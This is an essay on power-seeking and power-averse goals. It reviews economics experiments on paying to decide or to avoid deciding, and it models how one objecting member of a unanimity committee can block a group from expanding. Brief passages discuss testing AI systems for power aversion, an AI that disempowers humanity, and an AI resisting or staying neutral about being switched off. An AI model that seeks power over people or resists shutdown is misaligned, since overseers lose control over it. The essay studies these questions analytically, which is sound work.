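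Pikulina and Tergiman sorted the 178 players who had a clear highest price in both parts. Of these, 27.5% liked deciding and would pay $1.08 on average to do it, but would pay nothing for the result. Another 4.5% liked both deciding and the result, 47.8% cared only about their own money, and 11.2% cared about the result but not about who decided it.

Only seven players, or about 4%, disliked deciding. One turned down the 25 cents, and the other six would pay more for a fixed gift to B than for the right to choose its size. The paper's figure of about 36% of players with preferences for power includes these seven as well as the players who liked deciding.

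| Experiment | Like deciding | Neither like nor dislike it | Dislike deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gomez-Martinez and Herz, 1,514 people in six countries | 41.4% | 39.8% | 18.8% |
| Pikulina and Tergiman, 178 students (5.1% unclassified) | 32.0% | 59.0% | 4.0% |

The size of the offer may partly explain the gap in the last column. Pikulina and Tergiman used only one negative price, so they would have missed anyone who would give up less than 25 cents to avoid deciding. In the six-country experiment, people who avoided the choice gave up only about 8 pence on average.

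The two experiments also differ in what happens when someone declines the power. In the Power Game, B gets $12.30 and nobody sets the amount. In the six-country experiment, someone else makes the choice instead, so the 18.8% who avoided it were content for another person to have the power and can't have had the goal that nobody have it.

Sixteen of the 288 players turned down the 25 cents. The outcome alone gave them no reason to refuse, because a player who accepted could have taken $12.55 and given B $12.55, leaving both better off and still equal. Refusing makes sense if a player minded having the decision, but with a single offer of this kind we can't tell how many of the sixteen were just not paying attention.

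In other versions of the game, almost nobody paid for power alone when a charity took B's place, or when paying meant that a computer would pick B's amount at random. Players therefore seem to have liked deciding a particular person's payment themselves.

Some choices that look malicious in experiments on spite may come from a liking for power. In 28.8% of the cases where players paid or accepted the 25 cents, they left B with less than they had themselves. When offered the same divisions again as fixed options, they turned down 72.4% of them. Pikulina and Tergiman suggest that some people who burn others' money, as in Zizzo and Oswald's experiment, may like having the power to do it and care little about the loss. This wouldn't explain van Lange's Dutch participants, who chose between fixed amounts and so had no such power.

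### Not wanting someone else to decide

People may hold on to a decision because they dislike being subject to someone else's. In experiments published in 2014, Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz found that people valued the right to decide beyond what it earned them, so they delegated too rarely. They valued it more when the stakes were higher and when their interests were closer to those of the person they could delegate to. Bartling and his colleagues argued that attitudes to risk and loss did not explain this. But their experiments couldn't distinguish a wish to affect the other person's earnings from a dislike of being affected by that person.

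In *Decision Rights*, Neri and Rommeswinkel (2014) tried to separate three motives: freedom, which is control over one's own outcome; power, which is control over someone else's; and interference, which is someone else's control over one's own. They paired 244 students in Cologne. The first player in each pair bid for the right to pick one of two cards, one of which would pay him more. If he won, he would see which card was better for him before picking. If he lost, the second player would pick for both of them from another pair of cards, knowing only which one was better for her.

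Suppose the better card pays a player 75 points and the worse one 25. A player with the right to pick gets 75. Without it, he has an even chance of either card and gets 50 on average, so the right is worth 25 points to him if he cares only about his average earnings. Neri and Rommeswinkel measured each player's attitude to risk separately. After accounting for it, they estimate that players bid too much for the right to pick, by about a fifth of the difference between the two payoffs, or 10 points in this example.

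Players don't seem to have overbid to gain power. In half the rounds, the first player's pick also determined what the second player earned, but he bid no more in these rounds than in similar ones where it didn't. In another version of the experiment, the first player had no card to choose and no influence on the second player's outcome. Winning gave him the higher payoff, and all he could gain beyond the money was protection from the second player's choice. Players still overbid by about as much as before.

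In the versions with a choice of cards, a liking for power best fitted the bids of only 4 of 84 players on one statistical measure, and 7 on another. On the first measure, ordinary self-interest best fitted the bids of 39% of players, and a liking for freedom or a dislike of interference, which can't be distinguished in these versions, best fitted those of 56%. In the version without a choice, a dislike of interference best fitted the bids of 77% of the 22 players. Players are classified by their main motive, so these figures don't show how many would have paid to avoid power.

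These results probably also understate how many people like power. The first player never knew which card the second one preferred, so he could affect her earnings but couldn't intend to help or hurt her. In the Power Game, too, hardly anyone paid to affect another player's earnings at random. Neri and Rommeswinkel doubt that hiding her preference mattered much, because interference had a similarly large effect in an experiment without this restriction. But that finding tells us little about power, which loses most of its appeal when a player can't choose whether to help or hurt.

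Someone who dislikes interference welcomes any power that keeps others from making decisions for her, and may seek a lot of it, so her dislike is not a power-averse goal. She might refuse to give up a position in which she runs other people's lives, even if she has no wish to run them.

Hausfeld, Fischbacher and Knoch (2020), in *The value of decision-making power in social decisions*, also found that people rarely pay to hand a decision over. Participants could give four people, including themselves, 50 points each, or give themselves and one other person 90 each and leave the remaining two with 10. They could also pass the decision to the other person who stood to get 90, and would gain or lose up to 20 points for doing so, depending on the round.

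Of the 70 people analysed, 51% gave up at least 1 point to keep the decision. Seven percent wouldn't pass it on even for 20 points, although choosing the unequal split over the equal one was worth only 40 points to them. More than 85% never gave up points to pass it on, and the few who did were inconsistent.

This decision affected the participants' own earnings, so some may have kept it to make sure they got the result they wanted. People who always chose the same split, whichever it was, kept the decision more often than those who switched between the two. But some participants may simply like choosing. Those who kept this decision also tended to keep a useless one, in which they picked three numbers on a die before someone rolled it.

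### Avoiding responsibility

These results seem to conflict with research on *responsibility aversion*, a reduced willingness to make decisions that affect other people's welfare. *Computational and neurobiological foundations of leadership decisions* (Edelson, Polania and colleagues, 2018) found it to be widespread. Participants considered gambles with uncertain gains and losses, and could decide alone or defer to a majority vote of their group (KQED, *What makes a leader*). They deferred more often in rounds where the decision affected everyone's winnings than in rounds where it affected only their own.

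Almost all the participants in Edelson and colleagues' study wanted to be surer of the best choice before making it for others than before making it for themselves, according to ZNZ News' *Lead or follow thats the question*. The difference was smaller in people who held leading positions in real life, but the participants who were least averse to responsibility didn't win more money for their groups. Edelson and colleagues found that a fear of risk or loss didn't account for the results, and University of Zurich's *Lead or Follow* reports that a general liking for control didn't either.

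Later experiments by Bao, Edelson and Hare (2026), reported in *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion*, involved no gambling. Participants said which of two circles contained more dots, and a correct answer earned money for them alone or for their whole group. They were right equally often in both cases, but took longer and were less confident when they answered for the group.

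*Deciding for others makes us less confident*, from the Zurich Center for Neuroeconomics, reports that the difference in confidence remained when people had more time to look at the dots. It also remained when 108 participants learned after each answer whether they had been right and regularly saw summaries showing that they did equally well in both cases. Larger rewards alone don't explain the difference either, because in a version without a group, higher stakes made people slower but no less confident.

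In a further experiment, people could hand the decision to an expert who was right 70% or 90% of the time. They did so more often when answering for the group, and their loss of confidence was enough to explain the difference. Suppose a woman is right 75% of the time. When only her own money is at stake, she thinks she is right 72% of the time, so she doesn't hand the decision to an expert who is right 70% of the time. When she answers for the group, her estimate falls to 68%, so she hands it over. This lowers the group's chance of a correct answer from 75% to 70%, even though she was trying to help the group.

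A person who gives up a decision because she underestimates her own ability still has the ordinary goal of getting the right answer. If she could correct her mistake, she would keep the decision and be glad to have it. Most responsibility aversion seems to be of this kind, which makes it a burden of deciding rather than a final goal of being without power.

Uncertainty about what is best for others also explains why so many people can avoid responsibility in one experiment and pay to decide in another. Someone who judges dots or gambles for a group can make a mistake that loses the others money. Gomez-Martinez and Herz's participants chose between two options they thought equally good, so they had no wrong answer to worry about. A person may like deciding for others and still hesitate when she isn't sure what is best for them.

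The same reasoning makes the 18.8% who avoided the choice in that experiment harder to explain. If they really liked both options equally, they can't have avoided choosing because they doubted which was better. Nor were they avoiding being seen to choose, unlike most of the dictators who paid to leave Dana and colleagues' game. They may have wanted to avoid the small effort of choosing, or the guilt of leaving one stranger with less than another. Pikulina and Tergiman made everyone type something whether or not they paid, so declining saved less effort in their game. Far fewer people there disliked deciding, which fits the effort explanation, though the difference in the offers could also explain it.

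Some of the 18.8% may have a real aversion to power over others. But their goals are power-averse only if they can't pass the decision on without losing anything, or if they mind having passed it on. The experiment tests neither condition, so 18.8% is better treated as an upper limit on the share of power-averse participants than as an estimate, at least for this kind of power.

### Testing an AI system in the same way

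All these participants were people, and their percentages can't be applied to AI systems, which get their goals from training. The methods are more useful. Gomez-Martinez and Herz point out that surveys usually mix a liking for power with a liking for what it brings. An AI's statement that it doesn't want power would have the same weakness, and it might also just repeat what people tend to write about power. Observing what the system gives up to get or avoid power would be more informative.

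A tester could copy the six-country experiment fairly closely with an AI. The tester would look for two results that the AI chooses equally often, then let it choose between them or leave the choice to another system. Choosing would slightly raise or lower its score on a task it was trained to do well. An AI that accepted a lower score to avoid choosing would show some aversion to the power to choose, unless it was following a rule against making such choices or had learned that testers like to see it decline.

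How a developer words a rule of conduct also affects how we should expect an AI to behave. Like the agent with 2 units that was offered 10 more, an AI with extra servers could be indifferent to them, follow a limit on using them, or be averse to having them. It would go to some trouble to give them back only in the last case.

A test that offers the servers and counts refusals would miss these differences, because all three systems might refuse servers they didn't need. Giving them the servers without asking would distinguish the third system from the other two. The tester could distinguish the first from the second by making the extra servers helpful but not necessary.

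AI systems may also gain power because people don't want to decide. Someone who hands a decision to an expert who is right 70% of the time would presumably hand it to a program with the same record. A rule against seeking power wouldn't prevent this, because the AI would be given the power without seeking it. The Zurich Center for Neuroeconomics recommends that AI tools show their reasons and how uncertain they are, so that people don't delegate to them automatically.

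## When one objecting member stops a group from expanding

Even a rare goal can decide what a group does if the group needs everyone's consent. Suppose one person in a hundred objects to any growth in their group's resources, whatever the terms. A group of three people picked at random has about a 3% chance of including such a person, and a group of a hundred has about a 63% chance. Business partners and allied states can need unanimous consent, and perhaps so can a single mind with conflicting motives. These are all *composite agents*, which make choices by combining the preferences of several members.

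*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes a committee that makes a change only if no member's utility falls. One member wants pepperoni on a pizza and doesn't care about mushrooms, while another wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. They will swap a plain pizza for one with either topping, and either of those for one with both. But they won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse. An agent indifferent between the two would swap back and forth if swapping were free, whereas this committee keeps whichever pizza it has.

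Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences over a finite number of possibilities, as long as those preferences don't run in a circle. The economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a similar result for choices between lotteries. An agent may therefore behave like a committee without containing separate members. One of Wentworth's readers doubted that human minds literally need unanimity, and suggested that only the parts strong enough to block a particular decision have to agree to it. Wentworth has also had second thoughts, because members can sometimes do better by agreeing in advance to give up vetoes (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023, *Why Not Subagents?*).

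### Why members agree to gather resources

Members who disagree about how to use their resources may still agree to get more. If A wants to build boats and B wants to plant trees, they will quarrel over how to spend 6 units of money, but both gain from another 6 if each gets half.

Let d be the default, which is what happens if the members don't agree on a change. A plan p specifies who gets the new resources and how they may use them. Under a unanimity rule, expansion passes if there is at least one plan for which

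uᵢ(p) ≥ uᵢ(d) for every member i

where uᵢ is member i's utility. Wentworth applies the same test to markets. Traders can respond to an outside offer by also trading among themselves, so the market accepts the offer if some set of internal trades leaves none of them worse off.

If every member has an outcome-based goal and free disposal holds, at least one plan always passes, because the group can take the resources and leave them unused. But this works only if the members expect one another to keep to the plan. If B suspects that A will use the new money to cut down B's trees, B may object to the expansion even though B's goal is ordinary.

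Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *The Rule of Unanimity*, argue that requiring everyone's consent protects each member from costs that the others would impose. In their example, drillers impose costs on one another. An owner with newer equipment than most might support a collective limit on drilling, even if a simple majority then sets each owner's quota, because he expects the limit to reduce the costs that the others impose on him. But he could expect to bear no such costs only under a rule that requires everyone's consent.

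In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) study when every member can gain from joining a group. They represent each member as a set of probabilities, with higher probabilities for outcomes it favours, and define an outcome's utility for that member as the logarithm of its probability. To combine two equally weighted members, they multiply the two probabilities for each outcome, take the square root, and rescale the results to add up to 1. A member benefits if its expected utility is higher under the group's probabilities than under its own.

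Suppose one member gives three outcomes probabilities of 9%, 1% and 90%, and another gives them 1%, 9% and 90%. The group's probabilities are then 3.125%, 3.125% and 93.75%. Each member's expected utility rises from about −0.36 to −0.32, because the group is more likely than either member alone to bring about the outcome they both like best. Averaging the probabilities would instead give 5%, 5% and 90%, and lower each member's expected utility to about −0.45.

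Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never benefit one member without harming another. Their own method has the same limit when there are only two outcomes and the two members' probabilities differ. With three or more outcomes everyone can gain, though some sets of members are incompatible whatever weights the group gives them. These results compare being in a group with acting alone, not with the group's default, so they don't show when a group will expand. But they suggest why members who could agree on a particular way to grow may disagree when the only choice is whether to grow.

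### Three members and six new units

Suppose A, B and C hold 2 units each and can together get 6 more, for a total of 12. A and B each want as much as possible. C loses 0.5 for every unit of whatever it dislikes and otherwise has no use for the units.

If C dislikes only its own holdings, A and B can take 3 new units each. C still has 2 units and a utility of −1, so it doesn't object. C would block an equal split, which would lower its utility to −2, but the test requires only one acceptable plan.

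If C dislikes the group's holdings, expanding would lower C's utility from −3 to −6 however the group divided the new units, so C blocks the expansion. C would also like the group to give away the units it already has, but A and B would block that. The group therefore stays at 6 units, and it would have stayed at 12 if it had started there.

If C dislikes anyone holding units, its vote depends on what would happen to the units without the expansion. For example, outsiders might take some units if the group doesn't expand, but none if it does.

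| Units outsiders would take if the group did not expand | Change in C's utility if the group expands | C's response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | Blocks expansion |
| 4 | −1 | Blocks expansion |
| 6 | 0 | Is indifferent and lets it pass |
| 9 | +1.5 | Favours expansion |

A and B therefore have a reason to exaggerate what outsiders would take. If C thinks outsiders are equally likely to take 9 units or none, it expects them to take 4.5 on average. C would then expect to lose 0.75 from expansion, so it should refuse.

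The size of C's loss doesn't matter to the committee. C would still block the expansion if it lost only 0.001 for each unit the group held, even if A and B each gained a million times as much as C lost.

Thorstad objects that agents have several goals and won't always pursue one at the expense of the others. To show that an AI would disempower humanity, Thorstad argues, one must show that it would accept the consequences in exchange for power. This objection is much stronger for an agent that works like a committee than for one that adds up its goals. If one committee member cares about people, even slightly, the committee can't pass a plan that harms them on balance. In an agent that adds up its goals, a large enough gain to the other goals could outweigh that concern.

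A reader of Wentworth's post hoped that a committee structure might help keep AI under human control, since one member could veto every plan that would prevent people from switching the system off. The reply was that somebody would still have to build a member that wanted exactly this. Giving that member a veto doesn't solve the problem of how to give it the right goal.

### Consent, impact and rank

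A member with a rule against acquiring things can let the others acquire them if consenting doesn't count as acquiring. A stricter rule might also forbid helping others acquire them. In law, a person can be guilty of aiding a crime without committing it, and the philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin extend the idea to people who knowingly contribute to a moral wrong. Under a unanimity rule, C can't easily say that its consent contributed nothing, because the expansion couldn't have happened without it, whereas under majority rule A and B could have gone ahead anyway.

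Whether C blocks the expansion also depends on the voting procedure. If every member has to say yes, a rule against helping is enough to make C block it, because saying yes would be helping. If silence counts as consent, the expansion passes unless C uses its veto, which it will do only if its rule also covers failing to stop others.

The same difference in procedure matters for a member that wants to have little effect. Suppose C compares each of its acts with doing nothing at that moment. If silence blocks the expansion, saying yes would change the world by 6 units, so C stays silent and the group doesn't grow. With the same preferences, C also stays silent when silence allows the expansion, because a veto would then change the world, and the group grows. If C instead wants the group as a whole to have little effect, it has a reason to block the expansion under either procedure, and leaving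 the new units idle may not satisfy it.

A positional member usually cares about how the others divide the gain. If C subtracts 0.8 times the average holding of A and B from its own, giving all 6 new units to the others lowers C's utility by 2.4, so it objects. An equal split raises its utility by 0.4. C will accept any plan that gives it at least about 1.7 of the new units, so its veto gets it a share of the growth without preventing growth. But if all three members compare themselves with one another this way, with a weight above 1 instead of 0.8, distributing any new units will leave at least one of them worse off. A member who compares itself only with outsiders may be among the most eager to expand.

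The member least likely to use its veto may be one that wants the group to live on 6 units out of necessity. Once more is offered, that wish can't be met even if the group refuses, so a member that cares about nothing else has no reason to vote either way.

### What happens without agreement

C's veto can stop the group from growing only if the group doesn't grow by default. Suppose instead that the 6 units are interest on an investment, which will arrive unless all three members agree to cancel it. C wants to cancel it, but A and B don't, so the group ends up with 12 units.

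With a different default, C could do more than stop the growth. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed in 1896 that taxes should require near-unanimous approval. Rae (1975), in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, reads the proposal as requiring unanimity to continue public spending as well as to increase it. Rae also mentions Earl Landgrebe, an Indiana congressman who claimed to have voted against every nonmilitary appropriation in one Congress. If continuing an appropriation required every vote, one member like Landgrebe could end it.

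The following table applies these defaults to the member who dislikes the group's holdings.

| If the members don't agree | What C can do alone | Units the group ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| The group grows to 12 units | Nothing | 12 |
| The group stays at 6 units | Prevent growth | 6 |
| The group gives up its units | Prevent growth and renewal | 0 |

Goodin and List (2003) point out in *Special Majorities Rationalized* that a default can win without anyone voting for it, while any other option needs the required majority. Defenders of a veto may want this bias, as with the presumption of innocence in a criminal trial. Where there is no good reason to favour one option, the choice of default is arbitrary. There may also be no single status quo to protect, as when the members of a federation start with different policies. For a company that has grown by 10% every year, keeping things as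 they are could mean keeping its present size or its present rate of growth.

One remedy is to require the same level of support for every option, including no change. If A and B vote to expand and C votes against, neither option has unanimous support, so the vote is a tie. Goodin and List prove that no rule can give a minority a veto, treat both options alike and also avoid ties when one side has more votes. The 6 units will either arrive or not, so something has to break the tie, and it becomes as important as the vote, whether it is a judge or the passage of time.

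Rae concludes, more radically, that nobody can have a general right to live only under policies they have consented to, because doing nothing is also a policy and someone may object to it. Rae adds that a veto can entitle a person to keep a 27th fur coat that the group would otherwise use to feed someone's sick child. C's veto on growth could have the same effect if A needed the new units for medicine, even though it may look like a modest wish to be left alone.

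For C's objection to stop the group, the others must also be unable to act without C's consent. Liberty Matters' *Buchanan's Communitarian Contractarianism* (2015) distinguishes two kinds of unanimity. The first lets any people who agree among themselves go ahead. The second requires permission from everyone in the whole group before anyone acts, and only this rule gives each person a veto. If A and B can form a new partnership and collect the units themselves, C can refuse to take part but can't stop them.

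Sometimes circumstances give each member a veto even without a formal rule. In what Rae calls an essential coalition, such as a cartel, the others would lose the benefit of cooperating if one member left. But countries can suppress dissenters, tolerate a few or find other people to cooperate with. The committee model therefore fits three partners who each hold one of the keys needed to open a vault better than it fits a firm that could replace any of its staff.

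### A veto is also power

A veto lets C choose the default instead of having to accept whatever A and B decide. A member who wants the group to be weak may therefore want this particular power very much, but so may a member who just dislikes having others decide for her.

It can also make C a target. Alexander Hamilton warned in *The Federalist* that an ally who wanted a war to continue might use bribes and intrigue to keep a government from making peace, and that this was easier when peace needed more than a simple majority. Under unanimity, a rival that wants to keep the group at 6 units has to win over only one member. C may then help the rival keep its power while believing that it is limiting the total amount of power in the world.

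A member that objects to exerting influence may be unable to use its veto without doing what it objects to. Suppose two members, A and B, want to expand and a third, C, can veto the expansion. By vetoing it, C decides what A and B can have. Whether C can say it is only leaving things as they were depends on the default, which C may have had no part in choosing. A and B would expand if C were not in the group, so if C measures its influence against that outcome, blocking the expansion exerts a large influence and consenting exerts none.

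If C's rule is a side constraint against deciding what others get, C should allow the expansion, even if A and B will then use the new units to dominate many other people. If C wants to minimize domination in the world, it should use the veto, since overruling two people may protect thousands. It might even look for other groups to join to block their expansion too.

C may also dislike having the veto. If it dislikes this more than it dislikes the group gaining power, it could leave the group or give its vote to someone else, much as some of Gomez-Martinez and Herz's participants gave up points to let another person choose. If its replacement has no objection to growth, the group will expand. So the members who are most averse to holding power themselves may do the least to stop a group from gaining it.

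If silence counts as refusal, C still makes a decision by staying silent. Like the woman who learned to swim, C is responsible for the result whether or not it speaks, unless it gave up its veto before the offer arrived.

### Preferences about other people's affairs

When C objects to A's holdings, A may reply that they are none of C's business. Under a unanimity rule, this reply makes no difference, because every objection counts, whatever it is about. Giving each member the final say over its own holdings would avoid this problem, but it can conflict with even a weaker form of unanimity, which requires only that the group never choose one outcome when every member prefers another.

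Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that no rule can always respect both principles if people may have any preferences at all. The only liberty the proof requires is that at least two people each have the final say between one pair of outcomes, such as whether to sleep on their back or their side.

In Sen's example, at most one of two men may read a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. One man, a prude, would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let the other man enjoy it. The other man would like to read it, but would rather the prude had to. If each decides for himself, the prude refuses the book and the other man reads it, even though both would have preferred the prude to read it.

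The same thing can happen with the 6 new units. Suppose C would like nobody to have them, but would rather hold them idle than see A use them. A would like to have them, but would like it even more if C had to take them, because A suspects that C's modesty is insincere. If each may decide only whether to accept the units, C refuses and A accepts, though both would prefer C to have them. But if C gets them, C can refuse them, which leaves nobody with them, and A can then accept them, so A has them again.

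The economist Julian Blau showed in 1975 that the paradox arises only when people have preferences about one another's affairs. A member who dislikes only its own holdings has no such preferences, so respecting its right to refuse can't cause the paradox by itself. If the member dislikes holdings no matter whose they are, a veto lets it act on its preferences about other members' affairs.

Buchanan criticised Sen for putting every individual's choices under the authority of the group. Liberty Matters calls this ironic, because Buchanan and Tullock had started from the same assumption, that nobody may act until everyone allows it. If all acts were allowed at first instead, A could take the units, and C would have to persuade A to give them up.

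Almost thirty years later, in his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) distinguished two aspects of liberty: getting what we would choose in our private lives, and being in charge of the choice ourselves. Most people want both, but a power-averse member may want only the first. C might want to have no units without wanting the authority to refuse them.

To resolve the paradox, Sen proposed that each principle should limit the other, and that we should consider which priorities the people involved would accept. C might still dislike A's wealth but agree that C shouldn't be allowed to veto the expansion. The expansion would then pass with C's consent, although by the unanimity test it leaves C worse off. Sen didn't think we could resolve the paradox by asking who cares more. C's claim to decide about its own holdings rests on owning them, however strongly A feels about them.

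## Compensation, contracts and decision rules that get past one objector

A and B may be able to buy C's consent. The three members hold 2 units each and together could get 6 more. A and B would gain 3 each, while C would lose 3 because it loses 0.5 for every unit the group holds. A and B can therefore offer up to 6 units, but they need to find something that C wants.

### What C will accept as payment

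Giving C some of the new units won't work, because C minds them whichever member holds them. A and B could discard units instead, but each discarded unit offsets only one they gained, so they would have to discard all 6.

Suppose C also likes trees. Each unit the group spends on planting them is worth 1 to C, plus another 0.5 because the group no longer holds that unit. A and B can then make up C's loss of 3 by spending 3 ÷ 1.5 = 2 units on trees, and they keep the other 4.

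*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* shows how much a suitable payment can add to a deal. Alice and Bob must divide 100 tokens, which she can exchange for a cent each and he can exchange for $10 million each. If they can only divide the tokens, the usual bargaining solutions give them 50 each. If Bob can also pay Alice, he can take all 100 tokens and give her $500 million. This works because both value money, which C may not.

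The post also suggests that members could compensate one another with weight, a larger say in the group's later decisions. That might suit C if it cares how the group uses its resources. A member that dislikes having influence over others would not want this compensation either, but A and B could promise to plant the trees without giving C any new authority. If C objected only to owning things itself, someone else could hold the compensation for it, as the popes held property for the Franciscans.

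No number of trees will be enough if C would give up everything else it cares about to prevent any growth at all. A and B could then compensate C only by preventing growth somewhere else. If outsiders were about to gain 9 units, and C minded their growth as much as the group's, C might let the group gain 6 in return for preventing the outsiders' gain. Even this would fail if C had an absolute rule against consenting to growth.

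In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock treat compensation as a test of whether a harm is real. They argue that if a factory's smoke really harms its neighbours, everyone could agree to some scheme that taxes the neighbours and pays the factory's owners to control the smoke. If no such scheme is possible, even when organising it costs nothing, they conclude that the harm is only apparent.

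C's case shows a weakness in this test. A and B have to pay C if growth needs C's consent. But if growth will happen unless everyone agrees to stop it, C has to pay A and B to give up 6 units, and C owns only 2. C loses 3 either way, but the test would count the loss as unreal in the second case. Members who dislike resources will often have few of them, so they will struggle to pay others to forgo growth.

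### Pretending to object

Once A and B are willing to pay, C has a reason to exaggerate. In the table, A and B are assumed to believe whatever C tells them and to spend just enough on trees to win its consent.

| Loss that C claims for each unit the group holds | Units spent on trees | New units left for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the truth) | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

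A member that liked trees and didn't mind growth could make the same claims. But it should not claim to have an absolute ban, because then A and B would offer it nothing.

In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock expected unanimity to encourage members to hide what they really want so they can get a larger share of the gains. Since nothing can happen without each member's consent, the most stubborn may hold out for the whole gain. The time and effort spent haggling is wasted from the group's point of view, and larger groups waste more of it.

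This is why they think people might sensibly accept a rule that requires less than unanimity. Their example is a town where 20% of nearby property owners must object to block a zoning exception. An owner who hopes to be paid for agreeing will hesitate to refuse an offer, because too few neighbours may join the protest. But the rule would also leave a sincere objector without a veto.

A and B might be able to tell a sincere C from a pretender by waiting. A pretender wants the group to grow, so it loses something with each day of failed talks, while a sincere C loses nothing because it prefers the group as it is. But A and B also lose by waiting, and a patient pretender may outlast them.

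In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) studied yes-or-no decisions that need everyone's agreement, where each member alone knows how much they would gain or lose. They proved that, under mild conditions, the chance that the group approves an efficient proposal falls towards zero as the number of members grows. A large group may therefore fail to expand even if none of its members has a power-averse goal.

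### Agreeing before the offer arrives

Wentworth and Lorell argued in 2023 that members with vetoes can do better by agreeing in advance to contracts or lotteries, even though some outcomes leave one of them worse off. Nate Soares makes a similar argument in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. Suppose Alice and Bob know that they will receive one of two equally likely offers. One would give Alice $1,000,000 and cost Bob $1, and the other would do the reverse. If each vetoes any loss, they will turn down whichever offer comes, but if they agree beforehand to accept it, each gains $499,999.50 on average.

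Wentworth replied that many real systems, including financial markets, are not this well coordinated. Soares accepted that, but expected capable agents to find a way to take such gains "because they value the resources". C doesn't value them. Alice and Bob each have a chance of benefiting, but C loses whenever the group grows, so no lottery between growing and staying the same can make C better off.

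Here, a lottery between growing and shrinking the group cannot make all three members better off on average. Suppose the group either grows as planned or shrinks because A and B give away the 2 units they each hold. If it grows, A and B gain 3 each and C loses 3. If it shrinks, A and B lose 2 each and C gains 2. With a 40% chance of growth, all three break even on average. With a higher chance, A and B gain but C loses, and with a lower chance, C gains but A and B lose.

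A deal would be possible if A and B could use a large holding for something special, such as building a boat, that made growth worth 6 to each of them. With a 30% chance of growth, A and B would then gain 0.4 each on average and C would gain 0.5. But the group would have 5 units on average, fewer than it has now. C's loss is proportional to the number of units the group holds, so C will never accept a lottery that increases that number on average without some other compensation.

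Members might also agree to give up their vetoes before they know who will want to use one. Buchanan and Tullock imagine people choosing a constitution without knowing what their interests will be in later decisions. If each of our three members had a one-in-three chance of turning out like C, each would expect to gain (3 + 3 − 3) ÷ 3 = 1 from allowing the expansion. This calculation assumes they can compare how they would feel under quite different goals. A member who already dislikes growth when the group writes its rules also has no such reason to agree.

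*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* disputes Wentworth and Lorell's claim that agents who leave some options unranked will choose plans that are worse than others they could have had. It proves that such agents can avoid this by looking ahead and never picking a plan that they rank below another available one. For instance, a mule that can't compare hay with water may pick either, but if it picks hay, it shouldn't end up with less than it could have had.

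A critic replied in the comments that once the mule has set off towards the hay, it acts as if it had preferred hay all along. That is a problem for anyone who wants an AI to stay neutral about whether someone switches it off. It matters less for C's group. C prefers staying at 6 units to growing to 12, so staying is not worse for everyone, and looking ahead gives the group no reason to overrule C.

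### Adding, multiplying and bargaining

A group could instead drop the unanimity rule and combine its members' utilities into one score. Suppose expansion would change the three utilities from (1, 1, 1) to (4, 4, 0.5). Their sum would rise from 3 to 8.5 and their product from 1 to 8, so a group that maximizes either one would expand even though C objects.

*Nash bargaining* gives a different result. It considers only outcomes that leave nobody below the default, and picks the one with the largest product of gains over it. With (1, 1, 1) as the default, C's gain would be −0.5, so the group doesn't expand. The rule has to exclude losses explicitly because two losses multiply to a positive number. If B also fell to 0.5, the gains would be 3, −0.5 and −0.5, and their product would be positive.

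The next table shows how far each rule would let C fall.

| Rule | With two members going from 1 to 4, the group expands if C ends up above | With ten such members |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | −5 | −29 |
| Plain product | 1/16 | About one-millionth |
| Nash bargaining | 1 | 1 |

The plain product therefore gives C an effective veto only when its utility would fall close to zero, and that utility would have to fall even further for C to block a larger group. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* points out that multiplying utilities this way assumes everyone's fallback is worth zero, which makes it equivalent to Nash bargaining in a group whose members would all get nothing if they failed to agree. That may suit partners who can't survive alone, but C has a good fallback in the group as it is.

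These rules also differ in how they depend on the numbers we use for utility, which are partly arbitrary. If we measured C's utility in units a twentieth of the size, it would go from 20 to 10. The sum would then fall from 22 to 18, so the group would refuse under the sum rule, while the product would still rise eightfold. But the product depends on where we put zero. If we subtracted 0.49 from C's utility, it would go from 0.51 to 0.01, and the product would fall from 0.51 to 0.16. Neither change affects Nash bargaining, because it uses only the product of gains over the default, but the members would have to agree on the default.

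Nash bargaining also determines how much A and B should pay when payment is possible. They could win C's consent by spending 2 units on trees, but the product of the three gains is largest when they spend 3⅓. A and B then gain 1⅓ each, and C gains 2. C still has a reason to exaggerate its losses, because if it claimed to lose 2 for each unit the group holds, A and B would have to spend 4⅔ under this rule.

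The researcher Scott Garrabrant uses *geometric rationality* for a family of ideas based on multiplying utilities or taking their geometric mean. One is that a group should choose a policy, which may be a lottery, rather than just a single action. Suppose two people both want the only seat on a boat, worth 1 to whoever gets it and 0 to the other. Giving it to either one makes the product 0. Tossing a coin gives each an expected utility of 0.5, for a product of 0.25, so the group strictly prefers the coin toss to both of its possible outcomes. An agent that maximises the expected value of one fixed utility function never strictly prefers a lottery to all of its possible outcomes.

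Lotteries weaken the little protection that the plain product gives C. Suppose expansion would leave C with 0. Expanding for certain would make the product 0, so C seems to have a veto. But if the group expands with probability p, the product of the expected utilities is

(1 + 3p)² × (1 − p)

which is highest when p is 5/9. The group should therefore expand about 56% of the time. Under Nash bargaining with (1, 1, 1) as the default, it should never expand, because any chance of expansion would take C's expected utility below 1.

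### Members as probabilities

Lee and colleagues also use multiplication, but they apply it to the probabilities that members give to outcomes. Suppose A and B each give growth a probability of 90%, and C gives it 1%. With equal weights, their method gives growth a probability of about 48%, while simple averaging gives 60%. If C's figure were 0.01%, their method would give about 17% and averaging would still give 60%. As with the plain product, C has a lot of influence when its figure is close to zero. C would have a complete veto only at zero, which their model doesn't allow.

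If the only options are growth and no growth, nobody gains from joining this group. A and B would much rather have growth at 90% than 48%, and C would rather have it at 1%. They might all gain if there were a third outcome they all liked, such as growing and planting trees.

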